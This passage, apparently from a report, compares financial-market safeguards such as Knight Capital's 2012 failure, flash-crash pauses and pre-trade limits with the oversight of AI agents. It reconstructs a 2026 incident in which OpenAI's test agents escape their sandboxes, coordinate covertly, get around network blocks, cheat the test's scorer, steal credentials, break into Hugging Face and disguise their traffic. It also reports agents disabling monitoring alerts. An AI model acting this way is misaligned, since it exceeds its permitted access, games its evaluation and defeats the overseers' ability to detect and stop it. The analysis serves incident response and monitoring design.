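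No operator appears to have published a comparison of similar agents under fast and slow review, like the one TRACE provided for bonds, so how much review delay changes an agent's behaviour is still unknown. Using the design from Goldstein and colleagues, an operator could pair similar test tasks, randomly choose one from each pair for review within a minute, and review the other the next day. Telling half of the agents about the schedule would separate adaptation to a known deadline from habits acquired in training. If the informed agents acted no differently, the operator could treat the rate in the exposure formula as fixed, at least for that model and those tasks.

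### Secrets that expire and secrets that don't

The dealer's argument for delay is that other people could do harm with the record. The same argument applies to an agent's log when competitors, customers or the public might read it, because the log can contain source code, a draft bid for a contract, customers' names or a working access token. It doesn't apply to the operator's own monitor, because the operator has no reason to exploit what its monitor reads.

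In the last stage of TRACE, FINRA received reports of large trades in risky bonds within the normal time limit, even when the public had to wait up to four business days to see them. An AI company could likewise send its log to a monitor immediately and to outsiders later.

A delay protects only information that loses its value with time. The draft bid stops being sensitive when the contest closes, and the token becomes harmless once its owner revokes it. A patient's diagnosis is as private after six months as on the first day, so the operator would have to remove it or restrict who can read it. If the agent has found a security weakness, the right delay depends on how long the repair takes, so a fixed delay could end too soon.

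An operator could release part of a log early, as FINRA does with reports of large trades. FINRA publishes the price at once but withholds the exact size, which others could use against the dealer. Similarly, an operator could promptly disclose that an agent had deleted a customer's database, along with the time and the type of command, but withhold the customer's name and the contents of the files.

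It is harder to decide how long to hold the logs back. Jacobsen and Venkataraman could estimate what secrecy was worth to bond dealers because the same block changed hands before and after publication. Nobody appears to have made a similar estimate of what companies would lose if outsiders saw their agents' logs sooner, so a company that asks for a three-month delay cannot yet point to data showing that three days would be too short.

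## How do markets stop automated trading that has gone wrong?

Brokers and exchanges rely on automatic limits and pauses to stop malfunctioning trading programs. Investigators then work out what went wrong, which may take months. How soon a trade is published affects who profits from it, but doesn't stop a malfunctioning program. Failures across the American stock market in 2010 and at a single broker in 2012 exposed gaps in the automatic controls.

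### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital was a broker that accounted for about 10% of all trading in listed American shares. Its program SMARS took each customer's order, called a parent order, and sent it to exchanges as one or more smaller child orders. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the failure to code called Power Peg, which Knight stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers. Power Peg had counted the shares traded and stopped when the parent order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counting function elsewhere in SMARS and never tested whether Power Peg still worked without it.

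In July 2012 Knight was preparing for a New York Stock Exchange scheme for small investors' orders, due to start on 1 August. Knight's engineers wrote new code to replace Power Peg and reused the flag (a yes-or-no setting on each order) that had once switched Power Peg on. From 27 July they installed the new code in stages on SMARS's eight servers. A technician missed one server, and nobody checked the work.

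At about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, a system at Knight began sending staff automatic emails that named SMARS and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". It had sent 97 by the time the market opened at 9:30. The missing code had caused the error, so Knight had almost an hour and a half to find the fault before it did any damage. But Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

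When the market opened, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag started Power Peg, which no longer detected when an order was complete and kept sending child orders. SMARS turned 212 small customer orders into four million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes, or nearly 1,500 trades a second. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy. It had also sold short about $3.15 billion of other shares, which it did not own and would have to buy back. It eventually lost more than $460 million.

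Senior staff saw a large position building up as soon as the market opened, so detection was not the main problem. They saw it on a tool called PMON, which displayed positions after the trades had taken place. PMON raised no automatic alerts and didn't display the limits, so whoever was watching had to know them. It also fell behind when trading was heavy, and its figures that morning were inaccurate. The account where the position was building up held positions from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where the trades came from.

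That account had a limit of $2 million, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop orders. Its unwanted positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average. At that pace, a working limit would have stopped the orders within the first second.

Knight also had no procedures to guide staff in an emergency. Its technology team searched for the fault while SMARS went on trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Those servers then began running Power Peg too, which made the problem worse.

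In Schwartau's formula, the detection time D was close to zero and the reaction time R was about 45 minutes. The loss averaged roughly $10 million a minute. If it had grown steadily and someone had disconnected SMARS after five minutes, Knight would have lost about $51 million. That person would not have had to understand the fault, but would have needed the authority to disconnect a system that customers were using. The SEC concluded that Knight should have given its engineers clear guidance on when to do so.

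### Checks before an order reaches the market

The SEC had adopted a rule against this kind of failure in November 2010. At the time, some brokers let customers send orders directly to an exchange under the broker's identity, without screening them first. This "naked access" saved time, but a broker might not know about orders it was legally responsible for.

The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) explains why reviewing trades afterwards was not enough. It imagines a faulty program that places 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20, and a broker that takes two minutes to notice:

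orders = 1,000 × 120 = 120,000

value = 120,000 × 300 × $20 = $720 million

This is the exposure formula, with the result converted into dollars. The SEC's solution was to require checks before an order reaches the market. Under the SEC's *Market Access Rule 15c3-5*, a broker must have controls designed to reject:

- an order that would take a customer, or the broker itself, over a credit or capital limit set in advance;
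- an order with an unreasonable price or size, judged alone or together with others sent within a short period;
- an order that appears to duplicate another;
- an order that breaks a regulation that applies before entry, or that comes from someone barred from trading that security.

The broker must also restrict its trading systems to authorised people and make sure its surveillance staff receive reports of completed trades immediately. Most of the checks compare an order with a number or a list, so software can run them quickly without judging what the customer or the trading program is trying to achieve.

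With narrow exceptions, the broker must keep direct and exclusive control of these checks, so a customer can't loosen them. The limits on an AI agent likewise need to be outside the agent's control. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that OpenAI disclosed in October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring.

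The rule had applied to Knight for about a year when SMARS failed. Knight checked orders before they reached SMARS, but SMARS was the part that malfunctioned. Knight didn't compare the orders leaving SMARS with those entering it, although 212 orders going in and millions coming out would have been an obvious sign of trouble. Another control kept order prices within 9.5% of the market price, but it didn't cover orders like these 212, which had arrived before the market opened. When Knight assessed whether it complied with the rule, its staff mostly listed existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without considering what would happen if SMARS failed.

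A check has to come after the last component that could introduce an error. Approving an AI agent's plan at the start of a task gives little protection if the agent then writes a script that does something else, so the check has to examine the commands the script sends.

A limit on the total can also reduce the damage from an error that gets past the checks on individual orders. Suppose Knight had set a limit of $100 million on unwanted positions across the firm. At the average pace, SMARS would have reached it in about 41 seconds. If Knight had then lost the same share of the position as it actually did, about 7%, the loss would have been around $7 million. A lower limit would have reduced the loss further, but it might also have interrupted ordinary business on a busy day.

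### Five seconds in May 2010

On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones index dropped by nearly 1,000 points before recovering to end the day down 348, according to MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010). The SEC and the CFTC, which regulates American futures markets, investigated jointly and concluded that a single large sale of E-mini S&P 500 futures had set off the crash. This was the same contract that reacted so quickly to the early release of consumer sentiment data.

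WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* reports that a large investor used an algorithm to sell 75,000 contracts to protect an existing holding of shares. Each minute, the algorithm sold the equivalent of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. If other traders exchanged 10,000 contracts in one minute, it would aim to sell 900 in the next. If alarmed traders then doubled the volume to 20,000, it would aim to sell 1,800, even though the price was falling. A person watching the price would probably have slowed down.

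CME Group, which runs the exchange where the future trades, testified after the crash that the price fell by 12.75 points in half a second at about 2:45:28 p.m. in New York, as several traders sold a total of 1,100 contracts. The spread widened from its usual 0.25 points to 6.5. An automatic control called Stop Logic then paused trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the spread was back to 0.25 points, and the price then rose by more than 40 points.

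Five seconds was too short for anyone to work out the cause of the crash, but traders could enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, and CME Group (2010) credits this with the recovery. An exchange has an interest in praising its own safeguard, and we can't know what would have happened without the pause. Still, the spread had returned to normal by the time trading resumed, so at least some traders had placed new orders during the pause.

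The pause did not reverse trades already made, and some shares kept trading at absurd prices, sometimes a penny. The only offers left for those shares were stub quotes, placeholders that dealers never expected anyone to accept. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices over 60% away from those of a few minutes earlier. CME Group called for an end to stub quotes and for uniform standards, set in advance, for cancelling or repricing such trades.

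Regulators took much longer to explain the crash. They published preliminary findings after twelve days (Schapiro and Gensler, 2010, *Statement by SEC Chairman Schapiro and CFTC Chairman Gensler*) and full findings on 30 September, 147 days after the crash (CFTC, *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*).

### Price bands and longer halts

CME's current version of the automatic pause is called Velocity Logic. When a contract's price moves too far, too fast, Velocity Logic puts the contract into the state it is normally in before the market opens, according to Databento's *Market Halts, Volatility Interrupts, and Price Bands* (2025).

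American exchanges apply a related control to individual shares. They block trades outside a price band, which is a range around the share's recent average price. Trading can continue inside the band, so a brief error may cause no interruption. If the price stays at the edge of the band, the exchanges pause trading in that share for several minutes.

Other halts respond to a fall in the whole market. Sidley's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers* (2020) traces some of the price limits on futures to the crash of October 1987. Trading in S&P 500 futures stops for 15 minutes after a fall of 7%, for another 15 minutes at 13%, and for the rest of the day at 20%, according to Newsquawk's *US Equity Market Circuit Breakers*. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) reviews the four times that exchanges halted the whole stock market in March 2020, early in the COVID-19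 pandemic.

These controls respond to price moves, so they can miss a fault that causes only small ones. At Knight, 37 of the 154 stocks moved by more than 10% while Knight's own trades made up over half the volume. The effect was smaller in many of the others, so a rule that halted each stock after a 10% move would probably have left SMARS trading in most of the 154. A limit on Knight's total position would have stopped the orders in all of them without interrupting anyone else's trading.

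A pause also helps only if someone uses it to respond. Five seconds was enough in 2010 because many firms were watching the E-mini, and their programs could respond almost at once. An AI agent usually doesn't have many observers who can respond that quickly. If a safeguard paused the agent in the earlier worked example for five seconds, the agent would resume long before anyone finished the 20 minutes of triage. Unless another program can decide whether the agent should resume, the pause should last until someone lifts it.

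### A record of every order

After the crash, the SEC adopted Rule 613, which ordered exchanges and brokers to build a single database of orders and trades in American shares and options, the Consolidated Audit Trail. The rule set the reporting deadline at 8 a.m. on the next trading day. Data that arrive the next morning can't stop a faulty program, but they can save investigators much of the work of collecting and matching records from many firms.

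The SEC approved the plan for the database in 2016, but the database did not start collecting trading data until 2020, according to SIFMA's *Government in the Dark*. SIFMA, the securities industry's trade association, represents firms that help pay for the database and has long criticised it.

The SEC (2026) acknowledges that the yearly costs of the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) have grown well beyond its 2016 estimate, partly because trading increased more than it expected. An operator could similarly underestimate the cost of storing AI agents' logs, since both the number of agents and the number of actions each one takes may rise. Exchanges and brokers also disagreed about who should pay for the CAT. In July 2025 a federal appeals court struck down the SEC's funding model, mainly because the agency had not justified letting exchanges pass their share on to brokers. FindKnowDo's *SEC Adopts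 Two-Year Interim CAT Funding Model* describes the temporary replacement, which splits the CAT fees for each trade equally among the exchange or other self-regulator, the buyer's broker and the seller's broker.

The other dispute is about privacy, because the original design put investors' personal details in the same system as their trades. In January 2026 an amendment removed the requirement to report names, addresses, years of birth and Social Security numbers, according to PolicyRisk's *SEC Approves Tamer Stock Audit Trail for Privacy* (2026). Investigators can still reconstruct a crash without names, and they can ask a broker for them when they suspect someone. The delay this adds is small compared with an inquiry that lasts months.

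In March 2026 the SEC approved further cost-saving changes to the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT), including keeping its data for less time (XBRL International, *SEC pushes ahead with cost reductions to consolidated audit trail*, 2026). In April it opened a full review of the CAT with its *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026). SIFMA responded that the SEC should run the database itself and ask Congress for the money (summarised in *It's Time for the SEC to Take Direct Control of the CAT*).

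More than sixteen years after the 2010 flash crash, regulators are still deciding who should run and pay for the Consolidated Audit Trail, the record of trade data. On 20 November 2026 the SEC proposed rescinding Rule 613 to restructure it, according to Newsroom America's *SEC Proposes Rescinding Rule 613 to Restructure Consolidated Audit Trail* (2026). Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026) adds that the SEC would take over from 29 exchanges and associations, while firms would keep reporting substantially the same data. The public can comment until 25 January 2027. In August the SEC's chair had said that the transition would probably not be complete until late 2027, according to Markets Media's *SEC Chair Says Fundamental Changes Should Be Made to CAT*.

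### From milliseconds to years

Some misconduct becomes visible only in a long record. In April 2015, almost five years after the crash, the US government charged Navinder Singh Sarao with contributing to it by spoofing. Sarao traded E-mini futures from a house in London. A spoofer places large orders intending to cancel them. When these are sell orders, other traders see what looks like heavy selling and lower their prices, and the spoofer buys cheaply. Sarao pleaded guilty in November 2016, and in January 2020 a judge sentenced him to a year of home confinement. Economists disagree about how much his orders contributed to the crash.

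The checks in Rule 15c3-5 would not reliably catch a spoofer, because each order can have a reasonable price and size and stay within the trader's limits. Honest traders also cancel orders often, so investigators need evidence of many orders and cancellations to prove spoofing, and preferably messages or code that show what the trader intended.

The table sets out how markets divide the work.

| Control | Information it uses | Time it takes | What it can achieve |
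|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on orders | One order and the running totals | Milliseconds or less | Block the order |
| Automatic pause | Recent prices and orders | 5 seconds in 2010 | Let traders reconsider |
| Market-wide halt | The market's fall that day | 15 minutes or the rest of the day | Let people decide what to do |
| Audit trail | Orders and trades from every firm | Next trading day | Supply evidence |
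| Official report on the 2010 crash | Trading data from the whole market | 147 days | Explain the crash and inform new rules |
| Sarao prosecution | Years of orders and evidence of intent | Almost 5 years to charges | Punish the trader |

The controls that act fastest use the least information. They can be crude because a broker can resend an order that a limit wrongly rejected, and traders can place their orders again after a pause. An official who accuses someone of a crime needs far stronger evidence and has more time to collect it. Knight's engineers made the mistake of trying to explain the fault before they had stopped the orders.

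An operator of AI agents could divide the work similarly. Software could limit how many files an agent may delete and suspend the agent when it reaches the limit, and a person could read the log afterwards to find out why. The analogy is weaker for harm that is hard to quantify. A broker can express its exposure in dollars, but a single email containing a trade secret looks much like any other email.

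### Can late punishment deter an agent?

Relying on late detection is harder to justify for AI agents than for markets. Markets can tolerate it partly because people and firms fear punishment, and partly because exchanges can cancel some trades. An AI agent has no money to lose, and its task may be over long before anyone reads the log. Some harm also can't be reversed, such as when a thief has already used a leaked password.

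In the standard economic account of deterrence, delay matters less for a trader because a larger fine can make up for it. Suppose spoofing would earn a trader $100,000 and the authorities catch one spoofer in ten. A trader who cares only about money will refrain if the fine is more than $1 million. If the fine comes five years later and the trader discounts future losses by 5% a year, it has to exceed about $1.28 million. No increase in the fine would deter an agent that gives no weight to fines.

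The objection is right about agents, but it overstates how well punishment works in markets. Fear of a fine does little to prevent an accident that nobody has foreseen. Knight agreed to pay $12 million in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the market access rule, which was less than 3% of the $460 million the malfunction had already cost the firm. Knight had strong reasons to avoid such a loss and still left Power Peg on its servers. Cancelling trades has limits too, since Knight had to absorb the loss. Even in markets, then, late punishment works alongside automatic limits and can't replace them.

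Supporters of later review can reply that the law can punish the operator instead of the agent. The operator can pay a fine, hire staff and install better limits, so the threat of punishment can give it a reason to prevent harm even if the agent has none.

On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over its agents' July attack on the AI platform Hugging Face and over other incidents. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was foreseeable, that OpenAI missed or ignored earlier signs that its agents had escaped their test environment, and that it misled the public about its safeguards. The complaint also says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

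California is suing OpenAI under the state's unfair competition law and the law of public nuisance, which covers conduct that endangers the public. It wants a court order to change OpenAI's practices and, Boone reports, wants the company to give up any profits from them. According to Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, the state is also seeking repayment of money that people and organisations lost, and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant found responsible. OpenAI responded that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified. It said it had published a technical report and an independent one, notified the organisations affected and strengthened its safeguards.

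The court has not yet ruled, so the suit shows only that a government is willing to bring such a case. The penalties would depend heavily on how the court counted violations. If each of 80 losses of control counted as one violation, each defendant would owe $200,000, which is little to a large AI company. If the court instead counted each person misled by OpenAI's safety claims, and there were a million of them, each defendant would owe $2.5 billion. An order to change how OpenAI tests its models could matter more than either sum.

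Liability also depends on evidence, and the operator holds much of it. The SEC could describe Knight's 97 emails and its failed repair in detail. The California Attorney General complains that OpenAI answered subpoenas with mostly public material and redacted messages, while OpenAI says it has engaged constructively. If logs can be used against the operator, it has a reason to keep fewer of them or to resist handing them over, unless the law requires it to keep them and hand them over.

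An operator can also pay only as much as it has. Knight's loss left it short of the capital that regulators require, and within a year it had merged with another company. If an agent could cause more damage than its operator is worth, the threat of a lawsuit covers only part of the risk. That part might be small when a small company runs a powerful agent.

Another reply is that the developer can retrain the model. One corrected model can replace every copy in use, while a fine on one trader influences others only if they hear about it and expect the same treatment. Retraining also doesn't depend on the agent fearing punishment.

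Retraining a model can be too narrow a fix. In October 2011, Knight mistakenly used test data to generate live quotes and lost nearly $7.5 million. It changed the system responsible and added an item to a checklist, but did not ask whether its other systems could also send erroneous orders. Similarly, a model trained not to delete databases may still delete backups. Training a model against a monitor's alerts may also reward it for evading the monitor.

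The reply about liability is the stronger of the two, because the threat of liability can lead an operator to install the limits that Knight lacked before any harm occurs. Retraining can begin only after someone has found the fault, and every copy of the old model may repeat the mistake until the new one is ready. The operator therefore still needs a way to stop all the copies while its engineers look for the cause.

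## Where was time lost when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face?

When AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, most of the time was lost after people at OpenAI had seen signs of trouble. An internal team had noticed disallowed internet access more than six weeks earlier. On-call staff had investigated an alert two weeks earlier and let the agents continue. Faster log delivery would have saved very little time.

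The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the agents worked in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers meant to keep them off the internet, and OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure what the models could do. The sandboxes could still reach Artifactory, a shared service that supplied software packages. Agents used it as a message board and found ways to reach the internet through it. They went to Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, because they thought it might hold answers to the test.

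An unreleased research model carried out most of the attack, and GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the message board between 7 and 13 July.

### The timeline

Most of the times below come from OpenAI. The time of the last action at Hugging Face comes from noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, which summarizes Hugging Face's 27 July report.

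| Date and time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May, 17:06 | An agent leaves the first message for other agents |
| 26 May, 18:24 | Agents reach the internet through Artifactory, and an OpenAI team notices disallowed access at about this time |
| 26 June, 20:15 | Agents gain administrator access to Artifactory |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert, and on-call staff advise that the run need not stop |
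| 4 July, late | Artifactory stops working under the agents' activity |
| 5 July, 19:50 | After a second alert that day, responders open a security incident |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity evaluations |
| 8 July, 00:06 | Agents reach the internet again |
| 10 July, 09:41 | Agents share 14 working Hugging Face credentials |
| 11 July, 04:38 | A Hugging Face server reveals secrets to an agent |
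| 11 July, 16:07 | An agent runs the first command on a Hugging Face server |
| 13 July, 14:14 | The last recovered action takes place |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 19 July, 12:03 | A security tool at OpenAI raises the decisive alert |
| 19 July, 17:37 | OpenAI's responders begin stopping the ExploitGym runs |
| 20 July | The two companies realise they are investigating the same attack |

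OpenAI's three alerts all came on a Saturday or Sunday, and so did most of the activity on Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI hasn't said whether weekend staffing slowed its response.

### Warnings before the break-in

The team that noticed the disallowed internet access in late May also saw an agent using the message board, and on-call responders found the board on 27 June. Yet according to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the July outage didn't know about the board or understand what it meant that agents were communicating. Someone had understood at least part of the record, but that knowledge didn't reach the people who could act on it.

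The delay after late May also mattered because OpenAI was training new research models in May and June, including the one behind the attack, while agents could use the board and the internet. OpenAI later reviewed a training run that contributed to that model and found that serious unauthorised communication, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply as training went on. Training can reinforce bad behaviour that nobody catches, so a slow response can leave the developer with a model that is more likely to misbehave.

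The alert on 27 June was about agents scanning OpenAI's research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found agents using Artifactory as a message board and a way to move through the network. OpenAI doesn't explain why the on-call staff advised against stopping the run. One possible reason is that agents are supposed to attack software in ExploitGym, so responders may expect alerts about attacks during the test and treat them as false alarms.

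But the responders had found agents going beyond their assigned task. Agents that should have been working separately were communicating, and a service for software packages had become a route to other systems. Pausing an internal test would have meant losing some computing time and delaying research. The agents had gained administrator access to Artifactory the evening before the alert but didn't run their own scripts on it until 29 June, so a pause on the day of the alert could have stopped them from running those scripts.

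It is less clear that a pause would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI interrupted the agents eight days later and the effect didn't last. On 5 July its responders found an unauthorised Artifactory account and took the service offline. They rebuilt it, blocked the route that agents had used to become administrators, and removed the shared credentials. Evaluations resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet by 00:06 on 8 July.

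OpenAI had closed specific holes, as Knight Capital did after its bad quotes in 2011, but the models still tended to look for others. An earlier pause would probably have helped only if OpenAI had used it to find out why its agents kept looking for holes.

IANS Research's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) emphasizes the incident response. OpenAI's technical report acknowledges that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published the same day, says they "should have". The events of 27 June support "should have", because the responders had already found the message board without the benefit of hindsight.

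### Eighty-eight hours without a reasoning monitor

After regaining internet access on 8 July, agents took 88 hours to run their first command on a Hugging Face server. OpenAI already had monitors that could have checked for this kind of behaviour by reading a model's chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before acting. OpenAI used them on many training runs and on most of its internal coding agents, but not on these evaluations, so no monitor of this kind would have read the logs, however quickly they arrived.

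A monitor would have had plenty of evidence to read. One agent described what it was doing as "attacking third-party HF using leaked token, potentially outside intended scope". Evidence this explicit has a high D in Lorden's formula, so a monitor would need very little of it to raise an alert.

The agents had also been cheating on the test itself. Greenblatt reports that they developed a cheat for the whole of ExploitGym within four hours, then spent days trying to make the scorer accept it. Some agents had read the public version of the scoring code, which checks how an agent found its answer, but OpenAI's internal version had no such check, so much of this effort was pointless. Many agents already had the right answer but kept attacking Hugging Face.

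On 9 July OpenAI's network controls blocked one agent's attempt to reach the internet, and the agent then found a way around them. OpenAI doesn't mention the block triggering an alert. A blocked connection from a sandbox that shouldn't be contacting the internet is a good reason to alert someone, because it already shows that the agent tried to cross a boundary.

### A weekend at Hugging Face

Hugging Face recovered 17,613 of the agents' actions, according to its interactive replay of the attack, *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*. noze gives the daily totals.

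| Day | Recovered actions | Main activity |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday 9 July | 3,779 | Leaving OpenAI's sandbox and setting up a base elsewhere |
| Friday 10 July | 1,135 | Looking for ways in |
| Saturday 11 July | 7,677 | Entering Hugging Face's servers and spreading |
| Sunday 12 July | 3,892 | Exploring the internal network and reaching source code |
| Monday 13 July | 1,130 | Copying data and removing traces |

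About two-thirds of these actions took place at the weekend. On Saturday the agents averaged 320 actions an hour, or roughly one every 11 seconds, far slower than the two a second in the earlier worked example. Even so, OpenAI says they went from running code on one server to having administrative access across several clusters (groups of servers) in under 13 hours. There may have been even less time to prevent this. noze reports that a single stolen credential gave access to several clusters at 22:43 on Saturday, six hours and 36 minutes after the first command.

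Several of Hugging Face's security systems produced signals during the attack. According to noze, the company did not raise the severity of these signals as it should have, and did not connect them to one another while the attack was under way. So Hugging Face lost time both in gathering enough evidence for an alert and in triage.

Connecting the signals was hard because most of the agents' actions failed. In a passage that skybrian reproduces in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, the company describes the successful path as hidden among thousands of failed ones. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributes the eventual detection to correlating signals that a language model had sorted.

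The last recovered action came 46 hours after the first command, once the security team had cut the agents' network access. Secrets first leaked more than 11 hours before the first command, so the company might have had time to revoke the exposed credentials if a responder had learned of the leak promptly. That would have required a usable signal early on Saturday morning.

Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a high-severity signal pages a responder within minutes on any day of the week. This shortens the wait after a system rates a signal as severe, but the rating was part of the problem in July, so faster paging will help only if the rating has improved too.

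Hugging Face used language models to work out what had happened from the attackers' log, and says this took hours instead of the usual days. It first tried commercial models, but their safeguards blocked requests that contained real attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2, a model with freely available weights, on its own computers.

The agents had also disguised much of their traffic. According to noze, a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets that the company could recover after decoding the traffic. Even a monitor that received the log entries instantly would have had to decode them to find the rest.

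### Two companies with parts of the same evidence

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on Thursday 16 July without knowing which model was behind it. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected.

OpenAI's systems held evidence of what its agents had done. Hugging Face's investigation found the address of OpenAI's Artifactory service, although OpenAI doesn't say when. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and contacted Hugging Face again. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials while responding to its own incident. Willison (2026) notes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI discovered its responsibility while asking Hugging Face to revoke the credentials.

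Three days had passed since the first contact, and agents had kept running at OpenAI. If the companies had compared server addresses and account names on 17 July, and Hugging Face had already found the Artifactory address, OpenAI could have stopped ExploitGym two days before agents broke further into its own research systems. The comparison would have been quick, but neither company had a reason to make it because neither suspected that the other held the missing evidence.

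### Five and a half hours on a Sunday

The decisive alert, about unusual requests linked to Artifactory, came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July. It was 5:03 on a Sunday morning in San Francisco, where OpenAI has its headquarters. Responders began stopping the runs five hours and 34 minutes after the alert.

Agents did much of the day's damage in between. At 14:43 they used stolen credentials to read 956 secrets, including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool. At 15:59 they gained full control of an underlying server. At 17:34, three minutes before the responders began stopping the runs, an agent solved a challenge by the intended method.

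Some agents that day ran on a different model and used keys and code that earlier agents had left behind, so the slow response to the first attack had made the next one easier. But slow detection mattered little to the theft of the 956 secrets, because the alert came two hours and 40 minutes before the theft.

Stopping everything took much longer. OpenAI had blocked new ExploitGym runs by 20 July, and its staff reported on 23 July that they had shut down all work using that family of research models. Staff later found another version still in use and shut it down on 29 July, ten days after the alert.

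### How little of the delay came from log delivery

The table assigns each period to the main cause of the delay. Some periods overlap, so they don't add up to a total.

| Period | Length | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI team notices disallowed access, until the first alert | 32 days | The observation did not reach people who could act |
| First alert, until OpenAI opens a security incident | 8 days | Staff decided not to stop the run |
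| Agents regain internet access, until the first command at Hugging Face | 88 hours | No reasoning monitor covered the evaluations |
| First command, until the last action at Hugging Face | 46 hours | Hugging Face did not connect the signals or rate them as severe enough |
| Last action at Hugging Face, until OpenAI's decisive alert | Nearly 6 days | OpenAI still had no reasoning monitor on the runs |
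| Companies' first contact, until they make the link | 3 days | Neither compared its evidence with the other's |
| Decisive alert, until OpenAI begins stopping the runs | 5 hours 34 minutes | Triage and the decision to stop |

Even if OpenAI's logs took two hours to arrive, like the slowest cloud logs in the earlier comparison, instant delivery would have saved only two of the 276 hours between the agents' return to the internet on 8 July and the decisive alert. It would not have changed the decision on 27 June, when staff already had the important facts. OpenAI doesn't list slow log delivery among the causes, and Hugging Face's main difficulty was connecting signals it had already received.

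Slow log delivery could have mattered if everything else had worked. A two-hour delay is almost a third of the time between the first command at Hugging Face and the moment a stolen credential gave the agents access to several clusters. Once a company has fixed its coverage and triage, log delivery may be the slowest part of its monitoring.

### OpenAI's new 30-minute limits

OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or an evaluation. For models in its more powerful Astra class, it requires this monitoring for all tool use.

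OpenAI aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes after monitoring detects concerning activity. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If the people paged can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It is also building a system that automatically ends an evaluation if nobody answers the page quickly, and tools that let responders halt every run of a given type at once.

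On 27 June the agents kept running because staff saw no need to stop them, whereas the new rule requires a pause unless staff can show that the alert is false. If the same limits had applied to the alert on 19 July, staff would have had to pause the runs by 13:03, 100 minutes before agents read the 956 secrets. This assumes that the alert would have counted as severe, that the pause would have worked immediately, and that the rule covers security tools, although OpenAI describes it mainly for chain-of-thought monitors.

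An hour would still allow about 320 actions at Saturday's average rate. That is far fewer than the 12,699 recovered actions from 11 July onwards, but an hour would be too late to stop an agent that deletes a database in nine seconds. The limits also start only when monitoring flags a problem, so they don't limit how long it takes to find one.

Knight's losses support pausing an agent first and investigating afterwards. An unnecessary pause in an internal test does little harm by comparison, so OpenAI could tolerate many of them. Letting the agent continue during triage makes more sense when an interruption could itself do harm, for example halfway through moving a customer's database.

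The rule also depends on what counts as a false alarm. The staff who investigated on 27 June knew the scanning was real and still thought the run could continue. Someone who sees hacking as normal during a hacking test could make the same decision again. OpenAI is writing severity levels to guide these decisions. Its examples include attempts to cross a boundary and unauthorised coordination between agents, both of which would have applied on 27 June.

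### Would the new monitor have given a day's warning?

OpenAI claims that its current chain-of-thought monitoring would have caught "the initial relevant activity" and paged its security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. OpenAI bases this claim on tests it ran after the incident.

The claim is vague because it doesn't specify when the breach began. If the breach began with the leak of secrets at 04:38 on 11 July, the alert would have come before 04:38 on 10 July, about five hours before agents shared the 14 credentials. If it began with the first command, the alert could have come as late as 16:07 on 10 July, when those credentials were already on the message board. A monitor that caught the agents returning to the internet on 8 July would have given more than three days' warning. So either "more than a day" is a cautious figure, or the monitor would have missed the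 early activity.

Hindsight is a more serious problem. OpenAI says it used what it learned from the investigation to improve the monitoring's recall (the share of real cases it flags) for the kinds of behaviour seen in this incident. Good results from testing the monitoring on the same incident therefore don't show how well it would detect a different kind of attack.

The number of agents makes the claim more plausible, however. Suppose a weak monitor flags each misbehaving agent with a probability of only 1%. If its chances of catching different agents are independent, the probability of at least one alert among n agents is

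1 − 0.99ⁿ

With 100 agents, that probability is 63%, and with 1,200 it is over 99.99%. The true probability would be lower because agents running the same model tend to reason alike, so a monitor that misses one may miss many. Even so, the monitor didn't need excellent recall to raise one alert, because it had hundreds of chances and much of the agents' reasoning was explicit.

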